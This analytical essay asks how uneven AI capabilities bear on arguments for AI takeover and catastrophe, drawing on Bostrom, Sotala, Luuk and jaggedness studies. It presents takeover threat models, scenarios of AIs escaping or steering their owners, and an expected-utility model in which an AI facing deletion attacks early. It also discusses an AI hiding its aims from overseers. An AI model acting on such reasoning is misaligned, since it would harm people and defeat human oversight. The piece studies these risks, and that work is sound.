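# Uneven AI capabilities and the risk arguments that assume superiority in every domain

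## Uneven ability and what "superhuman" can mean

Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, outperform human specialists at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued that a capable enough system could take power from humanity, deceive its overseers, or carry out a hostile plan over months or years. The unevenness matters for these arguments because some assume a system that outperforms people at everything important, while others assume much less ability.

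Two short arguments show the difference. In the "everything argument", an AI better than humans at everything could defeat humans in any contest, so a hostile one could defeat humanity. In the narrower "intrusion argument", an AI better than humans at breaking into computers could shut down power grids, water supplies and hospitals, so a hostile one could cripple essential services.

Suppose a system surpasses people at programming, mathematics, biology and persuasion but loses track of any project that lasts more than a week. A contest with all of humanity would presumably last longer than that. The everything argument does not apply to this system, because the argument's premise is false. The system might still win by some route that involves no long projects, but anyone who thinks so needs a different argument. The intrusion argument still applies if the break-in takes less than a week,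 and it would apply even if the system were also bad at biology and persuasion. The argument has other gaps, since a stolen password does not automatically lead to a blackout, but it does not depend on skills in unrelated fields.

### Profile, peak and floor

A capability profile is a system's level of ability in each of a set of domains, compared with a stated group of humans. Write $a_i$ for the AI's level in domain $i$ and $h_i$ for the human group's level in the same domain. The peak of the profile is the domain, or the few domains, where the AI is strongest. The floor is the lowest level it reaches across all the domains considered. Across-the-board superiority then means

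$$a_i > h_i \quad \text{for every domain } i \text{ that bears on the outcome.}$$

This condition fails if the system is below the human level in even one relevant domain. The intrusion argument requires only $a_k \geq t$ in a single domain $k$, where $t$ is the level of skill needed for the attack. A system whose strongest domain is $k$ can meet that condition however weak it is elsewhere. Neither condition depends on the system's average ability across domains, which is a reason to be wary of any single score for "how smart" a model is.

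The floor depends heavily on which domains are on the list. If the list included juggling, the floor for nearly every AI system would fall below the level of the average adult, even though juggling is irrelevant to safety. This is why the list is restricted to domains that affect the outcome.

An AI system's abilities are called uneven or jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern. Human abilities are uneven too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) mentions our very limited working memory, our slow arithmetic and how quickly we forget what we have learned. People rarely think of these as gaps because everyone they know has them.

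### Superhuman compared with whom

"Superhuman" implies a comparison, but writers use different standards. The average adult is a low standard in organic chemistry, which most adults know almost nothing about, and a high one in crossing a cluttered room. A working expert is a higher standard within their own field. The mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, compared his machine with any individual "however clever". Comparing AI with an organisation means comparing it with hundreds of experts who divide the work, keep records and catch one another's mistakes. Civilisation as a whole also has factories, armies and accumulated knowledge.

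It is easy to confuse these meanings of "superhuman". An AI that finds software flaws faster than the best human hacker has outperformed an individual, but it may or may not outperform a large bank's combined defence, which includes a security department, its suppliers, other banks that share warnings, and the police. Conversely, a model no better than an ordinary expert could outwork an organisation if someone ran ten thousand copies of it and the copies cooperated well.

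Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the vocabulary for much of the later debate, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than "humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows a few gaps, any of which could fall in a domain that decides a conflict. The definition also doesn't specify which humans are the comparison. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel also quote, Bostrom is more explicit. He imagines a machine that reaches the human baseline, later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and then attains "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond that.

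Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, sets out a stricter scheme in *Superintelligent*, a glossary entry last updated in 2016. The scheme grades performance in one domain at a time. A subhuman system does worse than most humans, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman system beats every human most of the time and most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman one beats all humans by a significant margin, and an optimal one performs as well as possible. The optimal grade covers domains like noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a careful human. To count as a superintelligence, a system has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

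Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which are described in *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of that part of his book. A speed superintelligence thinks as a human does but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at work that divides into parallel pieces. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, but according to the summary, it need not be better or faster than humans at the things humans can do. Bostrom's scheme therefore allows for a system that is extraordinary at some tasks and unremarkable at others, although such a system would fit awkwardly with his general definition.

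Bostrom's term for victory is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* describes as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. According to the entry, this depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today, and dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to stay safe from later attacks. The everything argument concludes that an AI could gain something like this advantage, whereas the intrusion argument concludes only that an AI could do severe damage, which is partly why it requires less ability. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on long-term AI risk, drew on this difference when he coined "crucial capability" for an ability that could make an AI catastrophically dangerous without superintelligence.

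### From Moravec to "jagged" AI

Long before language models, researchers noticed that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Moravec (1988) wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox. A common explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over many millions of years and so feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly. Arithmetic is the extreme case. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after years of hand calculation, but his result was correct only up to the 527th digit, whereas in 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

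Moravec drew a broad distinction between abstract thought and physical skills. The metaphor now in use, which comes from an experiment on management consultants, describes a finer distinction among tasks that look alike to a person and belong to the same afternoon's work. The machine can do some of these tasks but not others.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with the Boston Consulting Group on 758 of its consultants. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Each consultant first did a task without help, to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. About half the consultants, 385, did 18 tasks involved in inventing and launching a new product, all of which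 the researchers judged to be within the model's abilities. On average, those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Their quality scores were also higher, at 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 plus the introduction, compared with 4.38 without AI.

The other 373 consultants got a business problem that combined figures with interview notes, and using AI made them less likely to solve it correctly. Without AI, 84% reached the correct answer, compared with 71% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction. The abstract describes AI users as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the gap is 19 percentage points, or a relative drop of about 22%. The AI users' answers still scored higher for coherence.

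The researchers went looking for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong and had trouble finding one, as Ethan Mollick recounted in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, on his blog One Useful Thing. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks existed in 2023 and that elite professionals did not reliably spot them, but not how common they were. It also measured people working with an AI, so its results can include human error, such as a consultant trusting a bad answer too much, as well as the AI's own errors. The experiment is out of date as evidence about models in 2026.

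The phrase "jagged intelligence" followed a year later. O'Toole (2026) traces its origin in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the term as his own coinage to describe how leading models could solve complex mathematics problems but fail at very easy ones. His example was a model that failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Three minutes later Mollick replied with a link to the consultant study, and Karpathy conceded he might have come across it. O'Toole thinks the study probably inspired the phrase. Newspapers tend to credit Karpathy alone, as does Metz (2026) in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*.

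Metz also quotes a remark by Karpathy that comes closer to explaining why the word caught on. In people, Karpathy wrote, many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. That correlation makes "smart" a useful word for a person. An employer can safely assume that a candidate with a doctorate in physics can also count objects in a picture. People keep making the same inference about AI models, even though it fails for them.

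Mollick extended the term again in April 2025, when he considered whether OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 amounted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks as humans do (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not know, because the definition is unsettled, but he thought one could credibly call them "Jagged AGI". By this he meant that they are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that human expertise is often needed to find where they fail.

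People disagree about whether the jaggedness will last. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues that it may. She says that training by trial and reward works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, but poorly for something like business strategy, whose results take years to arrive. Some jobs also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which colleague to telephone when the official form does not work. Others require hands, or involve adversaries who try to make the model fail. The economist Alex Imas, however, told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing", and many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others listed in 2024 have gone. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Toner also expects models to keep improving and accepts that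 they may eventually surpass people at most or all things. She is interested in the order in which abilities arrive, and thinks that the uneven period before models reach that point could be disruptive and risky.

### Intelligence as more than one quantity

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more radical complaint in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*: that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He argued that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but nobody calls squirrels superhuman.

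Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to reach goals in environments. They argue that there are enormously many goals and environments, and that no weighting of them is privileged over the others. Any formula that reduces them to one number will therefore have rivals that are about as plausible and give a very different result.

In an invented example, an AI scores 9 in mathematics and 2 in practical planning, while a person scores 5 in both. With equal weights, the AI averages 5.5 and the person 5. With a weight of 0.7 on planning and 0.3 on mathematics, the AI's average falls to 4.1 and the person's stays at 5. Which of them is smarter therefore depends on how the two abilities are weighted.

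But if the AI scored 9 and 6, it would come out ahead under every choice of weights. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), makes this point with baseball. Playing center field has many dimensions, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league center fielder is far better at it than the post's author because they are better at each component skill. Across-the-board superiority likewise requires a ranking within each domain but no way to weigh domains against each other, so the objection doesn't refute the everything argument. It doesn't refute the intrusion argument either, because that argument compares abilities in only one domain.

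Uneven ability does undermine arguments that need a single scale of intelligence. Toner singles out a chart by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner on which successive models rise from "preschooler" through "smart high schooler" towards an automated AI researcher. Extending the line predicts nothing specific unless the vertical axis measures something specific. Forecasts that "intelligence" will grow exponentially have the same problem, since, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, exponential growth requires a quantity to plot on the axis. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is less vulnerable. He defined his machine as surpassing people in all intellectual activities, but the explosion depends on only one of them, designing better machines.

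Kelly also made an empirical argument. Engineers always face trade-offs, so he expected that no single AI would do everything people do better than they do, just as two centuries of industry have produced no one machine that beats an average human at every physical task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise think lopsided systems are far more likely than a general superintelligence. If they are right, the premise of the everything argument is false when "everything" is taken literally. But AI might still surpass people in the domains that would decide a conflict. The industrial analogy is little reassurance on that point, since machines have transformed war even though no machine does everything a soldier does.

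A reader commenting on the CITP post questioned the baseball comparison, noting that everyone knows the component skills of center field and asking whether anyone understands the components of intelligence as well. Probably no one does, which would be a serious obstacle to making a complete list of mental abilities. But an argument about danger requires only a shorter list, of the abilities an AI would need to bring about a specific outcome.

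## How to tell which capabilities an argument needs

Writers who warn about AI often leave that shorter list unwritten. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), there are notably few accounts that lead step by step from what AI systems can do today to a catastrophe. A reader can usually reconstruct the list by asking five questions about an argument:

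1. What exactly is the harm?
2. What steps lead to it?
3. What ability does each step need?
4. Whom, or what, does the AI have to beat at that step?
5. Could another ability, a tool or a helper take that ability's place?

In the intrusion argument, the capabilities needed depend a good deal on the first answer. "Cripple essential services" could mean one city without power for an afternoon or a continent without power for months, and the second is much harder to cause because thousands of engineers would be working to restore the supply. The differences are larger still among the most extreme harms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose any real influence over the long-term future. An argument for extinction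 has to explain why scattered populations would not survive and adapt. Disempowerment might result from years of handing decisions to machines, without any attack. Sometimes the harm itself is still vague. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like and how intelligent an AI would have to be to provide one.

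To cause a long blackout, an AI would have to get into a power company's network, reach the systems that control the supply, do damage that is slow to repair, and keep repair crews from undoing it. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that each step in a pathway like this requires its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole. If a model finds software flaws faster than experts do, that is good evidence that it could break into the network, but almost no evidence that it could stop the repair crews.

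A step in a risk argument can require knowledge or access as well as skill. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) splits competence into intelligence, knowledge and control. Luuk defines intelligence as skill at picking ideas that survive testing, compared between systems with the same starting knowledge and computing budget. Control is the set of actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. An AI that already holds an operator's login doesn't need to be skilled at breaking in, and one with a reliable recipe can succeed with less intelligence.

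"Superhuman" is vague unless an argument specifies whom the AI has to beat. The skill level $t$ in the intrusion argument depends on the defenders, so a model that could shut down a hospital running twenty-year-old software might fail against a central bank. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the more general point that a model's potential for harm depends on where people deploy it and how its abilities spread through society, as well as on its technical characteristics.

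The question about substitutes applies to defenders too. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses it to work out what responders to an AI crisis would need. It counts a capability as indispensable in a given scenario if the response requires it and nothing else can replace it. In scenarios where humans lose control of an AI, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities rated so far were indispensable, and the response would fail if any one of them were missing. This is an early result, because the full list has 65 capabilities, but it suggests that an AI with only a few strengths could win if the defenders lacked a capability needed to counter one of them.

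These questions reveal what a particular argument needs, which may be more than the harm itself needs. Luuk writes the case for a fast AI takeover as a logical formula:

$$T_1 \land \big(T_{2a} \lor (T_{2b} \land T_{3a})\big) \land T_{4a} \land T_5 \land T_{6a} \Rightarrow Z^{*}$$

Here $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or", and $Z^{*}$ is the takeover. The first condition is that a superintelligent system exists ($T_1$). The second is that it either knows enough already ($T_{2a}$) or starts out ignorant ($T_{2b}$) and learns quickly ($T_{3a}$). The remaining conditions are that it quickly turns that knowledge into control over the world ($T_{4a}$), that knowledge and control together make it capable of catastrophe ($T_5$), and that it quickly misuses that capability ($T_{6a}$). Together, these conditions are sufficient for takeover. An AI well short of superintelligence fails $T_1$, which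 rules out this route but may leave others open. Luuk allows that know-how and access could be enough to cause harm, even with little intelligence.

### Every step, any step, or a trade-off

A list of abilities is incomplete until it is clear how they combine. In a conjunctive argument, the AI must succeed at every step. In a disjunctive argument, any single success is enough. In a compensatory argument, strength in one ability offsets weakness in another, as in an exam where only the total mark counts.

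The terms conjunctive and disjunctive are standard in discussions of catastrophic risk. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an EA Forum entry, explains that a conjunctive disaster is at most as likely as its least likely condition, while a disjunctive disaster is at least as likely as its most likely condition. The entry's example of a conjunctive model is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that the routes to AI catastrophe are disjunctive.

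If the steps are independent and their chances of success are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$$

$$P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Two hypothetical systems face the same three steps. The uneven system succeeds with probability 0.99 at two of them and 0.05 at the third. The even system has the same average, with a probability of 0.677 at each step.

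| | Uneven (0.99, 0.99, 0.05) | Even (0.677, 0.677, 0.677) |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance per step | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| All three steps must succeed | about 5% | about 31% |
| One success is enough | about 99.99% | about 97% |

The even system is six times as likely to complete all three steps. When one success is enough, the uneven system is more likely to succeed, at 99.99% against 97%, and the even system is more than 300 times as likely to fail at everything. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. When the sum of several chances is fixed, their product is largest if they are all equal, so spreading ability evenly gives the best chance of completing a chain. The chances of failure also have a fixed sum, so the even system is also the most likely to fail at every step. At equal average ability, unevenness therefore weakens conjunctive arguments and strengthens disjunctive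 ones.

The "average" here is the average chance of success across the steps of an attack. Estimating those chances from a model's test scores is guesswork, and two models with the same mean score on a set of tests may have different average chances of success.

In a compensatory argument with equal weights, the two systems rank equally because only the total counts. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* relies on a similar trade-off: AIs with roughly human abilities might still win by outnumbering humans and controlling more resources. This trade-off has limits, because if no copy of a system can perform a step at all, adding more copies probably won't help.

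In practice, steps are rarely independent. If nobody is watching a network, every stage of a break-in gets easier, so successes tend to come together and the chance of completing the whole chain is higher than if the stages were independent. When one success would be enough, this clustering lowers the chance of succeeding. Three escape routes past the same guard give little more chance of escape than one, since they all fail when the guard is alert.

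Dependence between the steps affects the even system more than the uneven one. If each step keeps its chance of success from the table but the steps can depend on each other in any way, the even system's chance of completing all three can be anywhere from 3% to 68%. The uneven system's chance stays between 3% and 5%, since it can't do better than its worst step. The chance of at least one success ranges from 68% to 100% for the even system and from 99% to 100% for the uneven one. The comparison between the two can also reverse. If the even system's failures never fell on the same occasion, it would complete all three steps only 3% of the time and would always succeed at one or more. That pattern would be odd, but a milder version is possible, for instance if a noisy break-in is more likely to work and also makes hiding afterwards harder.

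Most real cases mix the structures. In the simplest example, from *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a disaster happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. Cyberattacks are a more concrete example. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), defenders have the advantage that attackers must penetrate all defences, and attackers have the advantage that they need only one success. Both are true, because an attacker with an even chance against each of five layers of defence gets through all five only about 3% of the time, but has about a 96% chance of getting into at least one of a hundred such targets if the outcomes are independent. Having many targets helps an attacker who would accept any hospital much more than one who needs a particular power grid.

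When there are several routes to a harm and each requires every one of its steps to succeed, an uneven AI will do badly on any route that includes a step it is weak at. The danger then depends on whether some route avoids all of the AI's weaknesses.

### Sotala's case for looking below superintelligence

Sotala's blog series *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* answers critics who say that AI risk depends on a sequence of events, in which an AI would have to escape, then become powerful enough to take over the world, then do so too quickly for anyone to notice. These critics say the argument fails if any step fails. Sotala replies that there are several pathways, each of which could be sufficient, so blocking one leaves the others open. The full version is his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* in Roman Yampolskiy's collection *AI Safety and Security* (2018). He summarized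 it in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. A Polish translation of the chapter, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, appeared in 2024.

Sotala's chapter builds on *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), which presents a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. The catastrophe is at the top of the tree and requires both a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage and unsafe behaviour by that superintelligence. Each of these requires three further conditions. Sotala mostly sets aside the AI's values and asks whether the tree's capability conditions are stricter than necessary.

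Sotala thinks an AI could cause a catastrophe without a decisive advantage. An AI that destroyed most of humanity and itself in the same attack would not have achieved world domination, but it would have caused a catastrophe. He therefore defines a major strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other assets large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk that could do serious damage worldwide and kill at least ten million people. Disasters on that scale could also lead to worse ones, because they would disrupt institutions and make cooperation harder, so the next dangerous AI project would be more likely to go wrong.

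Sotala also thinks the tree requires too much ability. He points out that superintelligence matters to the classic argument only because it is assumed to include whatever abilities a takeover needs. An AI with those abilities and no others would be as dangerous, but people watching for superintelligence might miss it. He concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as crucial capabilities, while saying that others no doubt exist.

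This gives him a reply to objections like Kelly's. He writes that the AI does not have to be superintelligent in every dimension, "just the ones we care about". That answers anyone who concludes that there is no danger because there is no single scale of intelligence, but it doesn't establish which dimensions those are, or how many.

His example scenarios combine the level of advantage, the source of the AI's power, the way it gets free and the number of AIs:

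| Scenario | Strategic advantage | Source of power | How the AI gets free | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | Intelligence explosion | Escapes | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | Gradual shift of power to AI | People release it for economic reasons | Many |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Crucial capabilities | Escapes | Many |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | Crucial capabilities | Stays confined but controls its owner's decisions | One |

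In the last of these scenarios, a company follows the advice of its strategy AI until the company is too powerful for anyone to stop. This is the only scenario in which an AI gains a decisive advantage through crucial capabilities, and it does so with the support of an entire, very large corporation.

### Why an AI might act early with poor odds

The desperate AIs raise a separate question, about how capable an AI must be before it tries anything. The classic picture has it cooperate until victory is nearly certain. Sotala uses a simple model from Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, in which a rational AI attacks if

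$$P \cdot U(\text{success}) + (1-P)\cdot U(\text{failure}) > U(\text{cooperation}),$$

where $P$ is its estimated chance of success and $U$ is the value it places on each outcome. If success is worth more to the AI than failure, it attacks when

$$P > \frac{U(\text{cooperation}) - U(\text{failure})}{U(\text{success}) - U(\text{failure})}.$$

Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed one at 0 and cooperation at 40. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40%. If the AI learns that its developers are about to delete it, cooperation might be worth only 5, and any chance above 5% would be enough. Protection from retaliation also lowers the threshold, because it makes failure less bad. An AI that values the people now alive would have a higher threshold for any attack that might kill them.

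Rival AIs, like the threat of deletion, can give an AI a reason to attack early despite poor odds. Suppose an AI's chance of success is 10% this year, 30% next year and 60% the year after, provided no rival has moved first. If each year of waiting carries a 70% chance that a rival moves, the AI's overall chances are 10%, 9% and about 5%. If it is going to attack at all, it does best to attack now. If the yearly chance of a rival moving were only 20%, the AI's overall chances would be 10%, 24% and 38%, and it would do better to wait.

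An AI may attempt a takeover with far less ability than it would need to succeed, and a failed attempt could still kill millions of people. A clumsy early attempt would also warn everyone else, which could make the next attempt harder. Sotala stresses that the resulting turmoil could instead weaken society's defences against the next AI. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

The model also assumes that the AI chooses rationally, but $P$ is the AI's own estimate and may be badly wrong. A system that is brilliant at planning attacks but poor at judging its own limits could attack when it has almost no chance of succeeding. Sotala reasonably lists irrationality among both the factors that make an attack more likely and those that make it less likely, but this doesn't help predict what a given system will do.

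### What a list of crucial capabilities leaves open

Sotala's diagram joins biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation with "or". That is correct only if each is sufficient by itself, and listing them does not show that any of them is. Each involves several steps, and an AI with uneven capabilities may be unable to complete one of them. An AI that is skilled at designing pathogens, for example, would also need materials, somebody to handle them and a way to avoid discovery. Sotala partly concedes this when he says that an attack may require additional abilities, depending on the AI's goals and allies. For instance, an AI that depends on the human economy for electricity must either spare the infrastructure or be able to rebuild it, unless it doesn't care about surviving.

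Some of Sotala's evidence doesn't support the conclusion he needs. He observes that mass destruction doesn't take superhuman ability, since whoever commands a nuclear arsenal could start a world war and the Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox a year. But the commander has authority, and the Soviet programme had a state's factories and staff, so these are mostly cases of what Luuk calls control. They show that human-level intelligence is enough for someone who already has the means, but not how an AI would get the means. Sotala suggests that an AI could use one crucial capability to gain others, as when a persuasive AI recruits people with the skills it lacks. In that case the capabilities on his list are partly compensatory, and an argument that depends on this has to show that the AI could use the one it has to gain the others.

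The level of skill required also depends on the defences. Sotala says that how good an AI must be at biological attack to pose a major risk depends on how good the world is at biological defence. So no fixed level of ability is "crucial", and better defences can raise the threshold even for very capable systems. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as one reason to doubt that even a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage.

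Luuk used simulated agents to try to estimate how much compulsory authorisation, one kind of defence, would reduce the advantage of intelligence. The agents make discoveries by testing ideas one at a time, and more intelligent agents more often picked the best idea to test next. In a digital setting, the agent that Luuk labels superintelligent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When 10 of the 100 possible discoveries needed slow authorisation, it finished 2.8 times as fast. The simulation's design made a smaller lead almost inevitable, because intelligence never shortens a test or a wait for approval. An AI that could persuade an official to sign early, or steal the official's credentials, would not face the same delay.

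A list of crucial capabilities can help people decide what to monitor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that because AI abilities are jagged and will not all arrive together, policy should depend on three specific capabilities (highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research) rather than on a general threshold for AGI. An ability can be worth monitoring without being sufficient for disaster, as long as several of the likelier routes to disaster require it.

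### When the best case matters and when the worst case does

The table uses a single number for a system's performance at each step. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) instead considers the best and worst a system can do, and asks which decides the outcome. The best case matters more when one success is enough, as in research where answers are easy to check. One correct proof solves the problem, even after many wrong ones. The worst case matters more when a single failure can be catastrophic. Coey's example is a chatbot, where one case of AI-induced psychosis can have terrible consequences. Some tasks depend on both. A self-driving car is safer if it has superhuman senses, and also if it avoids mistakes that no human driver would make.

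A hostile AI would face both best-case and worst-case tasks, which people tend to lump together. Searching for a flaw in software is a best-case task, because the AI can check each candidate and discard the ones that fail. Hiding its aims from its overseers for a year is closer to a worst-case task, because one careless message could give it away. A system that is sometimes brilliant and sometimes foolish might therefore be dangerous as a hacker but bad at hiding its aims. For the overseers, preventing hacks and detecting hidden aims are both worst-case tasks, at least where a single missed attack would be disastrous.

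Coey also has a small model of work in which output is the product of performance at each task, so weak performance at one task lowers the total. If people can assign each task to whichever of human or AI does it better, a human's better performance can replace the AI's weak one. With the numbers used earlier, a human helper who succeeds at the third step 60% of the time would raise the uneven system's chance of completing all three steps from 5% to about 59%. Coey's model is about economic output, where the people involved want the job done, whereas a hostile AI would have to find a willing or deceived accomplice. Some messy jobs also don't divide neatly into tasks, as Coey notes.

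He also warns against judging AI by its worst performance. By the time a very uneven system reaches human level at its weakest task, its average and peak performance will be far beyond that, so waiting for its weakest abilities to catch up is "closer to the opposite of caution". He is right about any danger that requires only one strong ability. But when a plan requires many abilities together, the system's worst performance is the right measure, as long as it excludes steps that an accomplice or a tool could take over.

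## How uneven current AI models are

Checking any of these requirements against a real model requires measuring its strong and weak domains on one scale. Raw test scores don't provide that scale, because 75% may be excellent on one test and mediocre on another. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each of a model's scores with how a group of people did on the same test.

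### The jaggedness index

Suppose a model scores $x_i$ on task $i$, where people score $\mu_i$ on average with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ (roughly, the typical distance between one person's score and the average). The model's clipped z-score is

$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the human average, which beats about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. The cap $C$, for which Morris and colleagues suggest 3, stops one gigantic lead, such as a computer's lead over people at long division, from swamping everything else. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the model's $N$ z-scores around their mean $\bar z$:

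$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

A $J$ of 0 means that the model is equally far above, or equally far below, the human average on every task.

The Google DeepMind paper works through an example with two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest for strong American school students, with a top score of 15. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

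| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | -1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores average 0.49, and each is 1.50 away from that average, so $J$ is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z-scores average 1.38, and its $J$ is 0.91. With two tasks, $J$ is always half the gap between the z-scores. The newer model did better on both tests but gained much more on the weaker one, so $J$ fell.

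Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, since scores on another pair might have moved apart over the same months. On this pair, $J$ was almost bound to fall. Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score was already close to the maximum, and given its progress on the puzzles, even full marks in mathematics would have given it a $J$ of only about 1.0. A model with full marks on both tests would still have a $J$ of about 0.47, because a perfect score is further above the human average on AIME than on ARC-AGI-1.

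The scores also use different comparison groups, experts for mathematics and a general sample of people for the puzzles. If the mathematics scores were relative to average adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would presumably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and its $J$ would rise to about 2.0 without any change in the model.

A worse problem for arguments about danger is that $J$ doesn't show which domains have the highest scores. An AI two standard deviations above the human average at cyberattack and one below it at cooking has a $J$ of 1.5. An AI with those two scores swapped has the same $J$, although most people would much prefer to live with the second system. $J$ also doesn't measure the overall level, so adding the same amount to every z-score leaves it unchanged unless some scores hit the cap. The everything argument depends on the lowest z-score among the relevant domains, and the intrusion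 argument depends on the z-score in one domain. Both figures are in the full profile, but neither can be recovered from $J$.

A falling $J$ isn't necessarily good news, either. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that a very jagged system may still need people to cover its gaps, whereas a rising and smoother floor may indicate that a model can carry out complex plans. They call for research on this.

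Profiles built from domain averages also hide unevenness inside each domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question perfectly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, sometimes because of small changes in wording, length or formatting. A model with a high average score in network security could therefore still fail in baffling ways on particular networks.

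### A profile in ten parts

The Gemini example covers only two domains, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, in ten. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test results tend to go together in people. Each domain is worth ten points, so a system that matched a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100.

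| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit won't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
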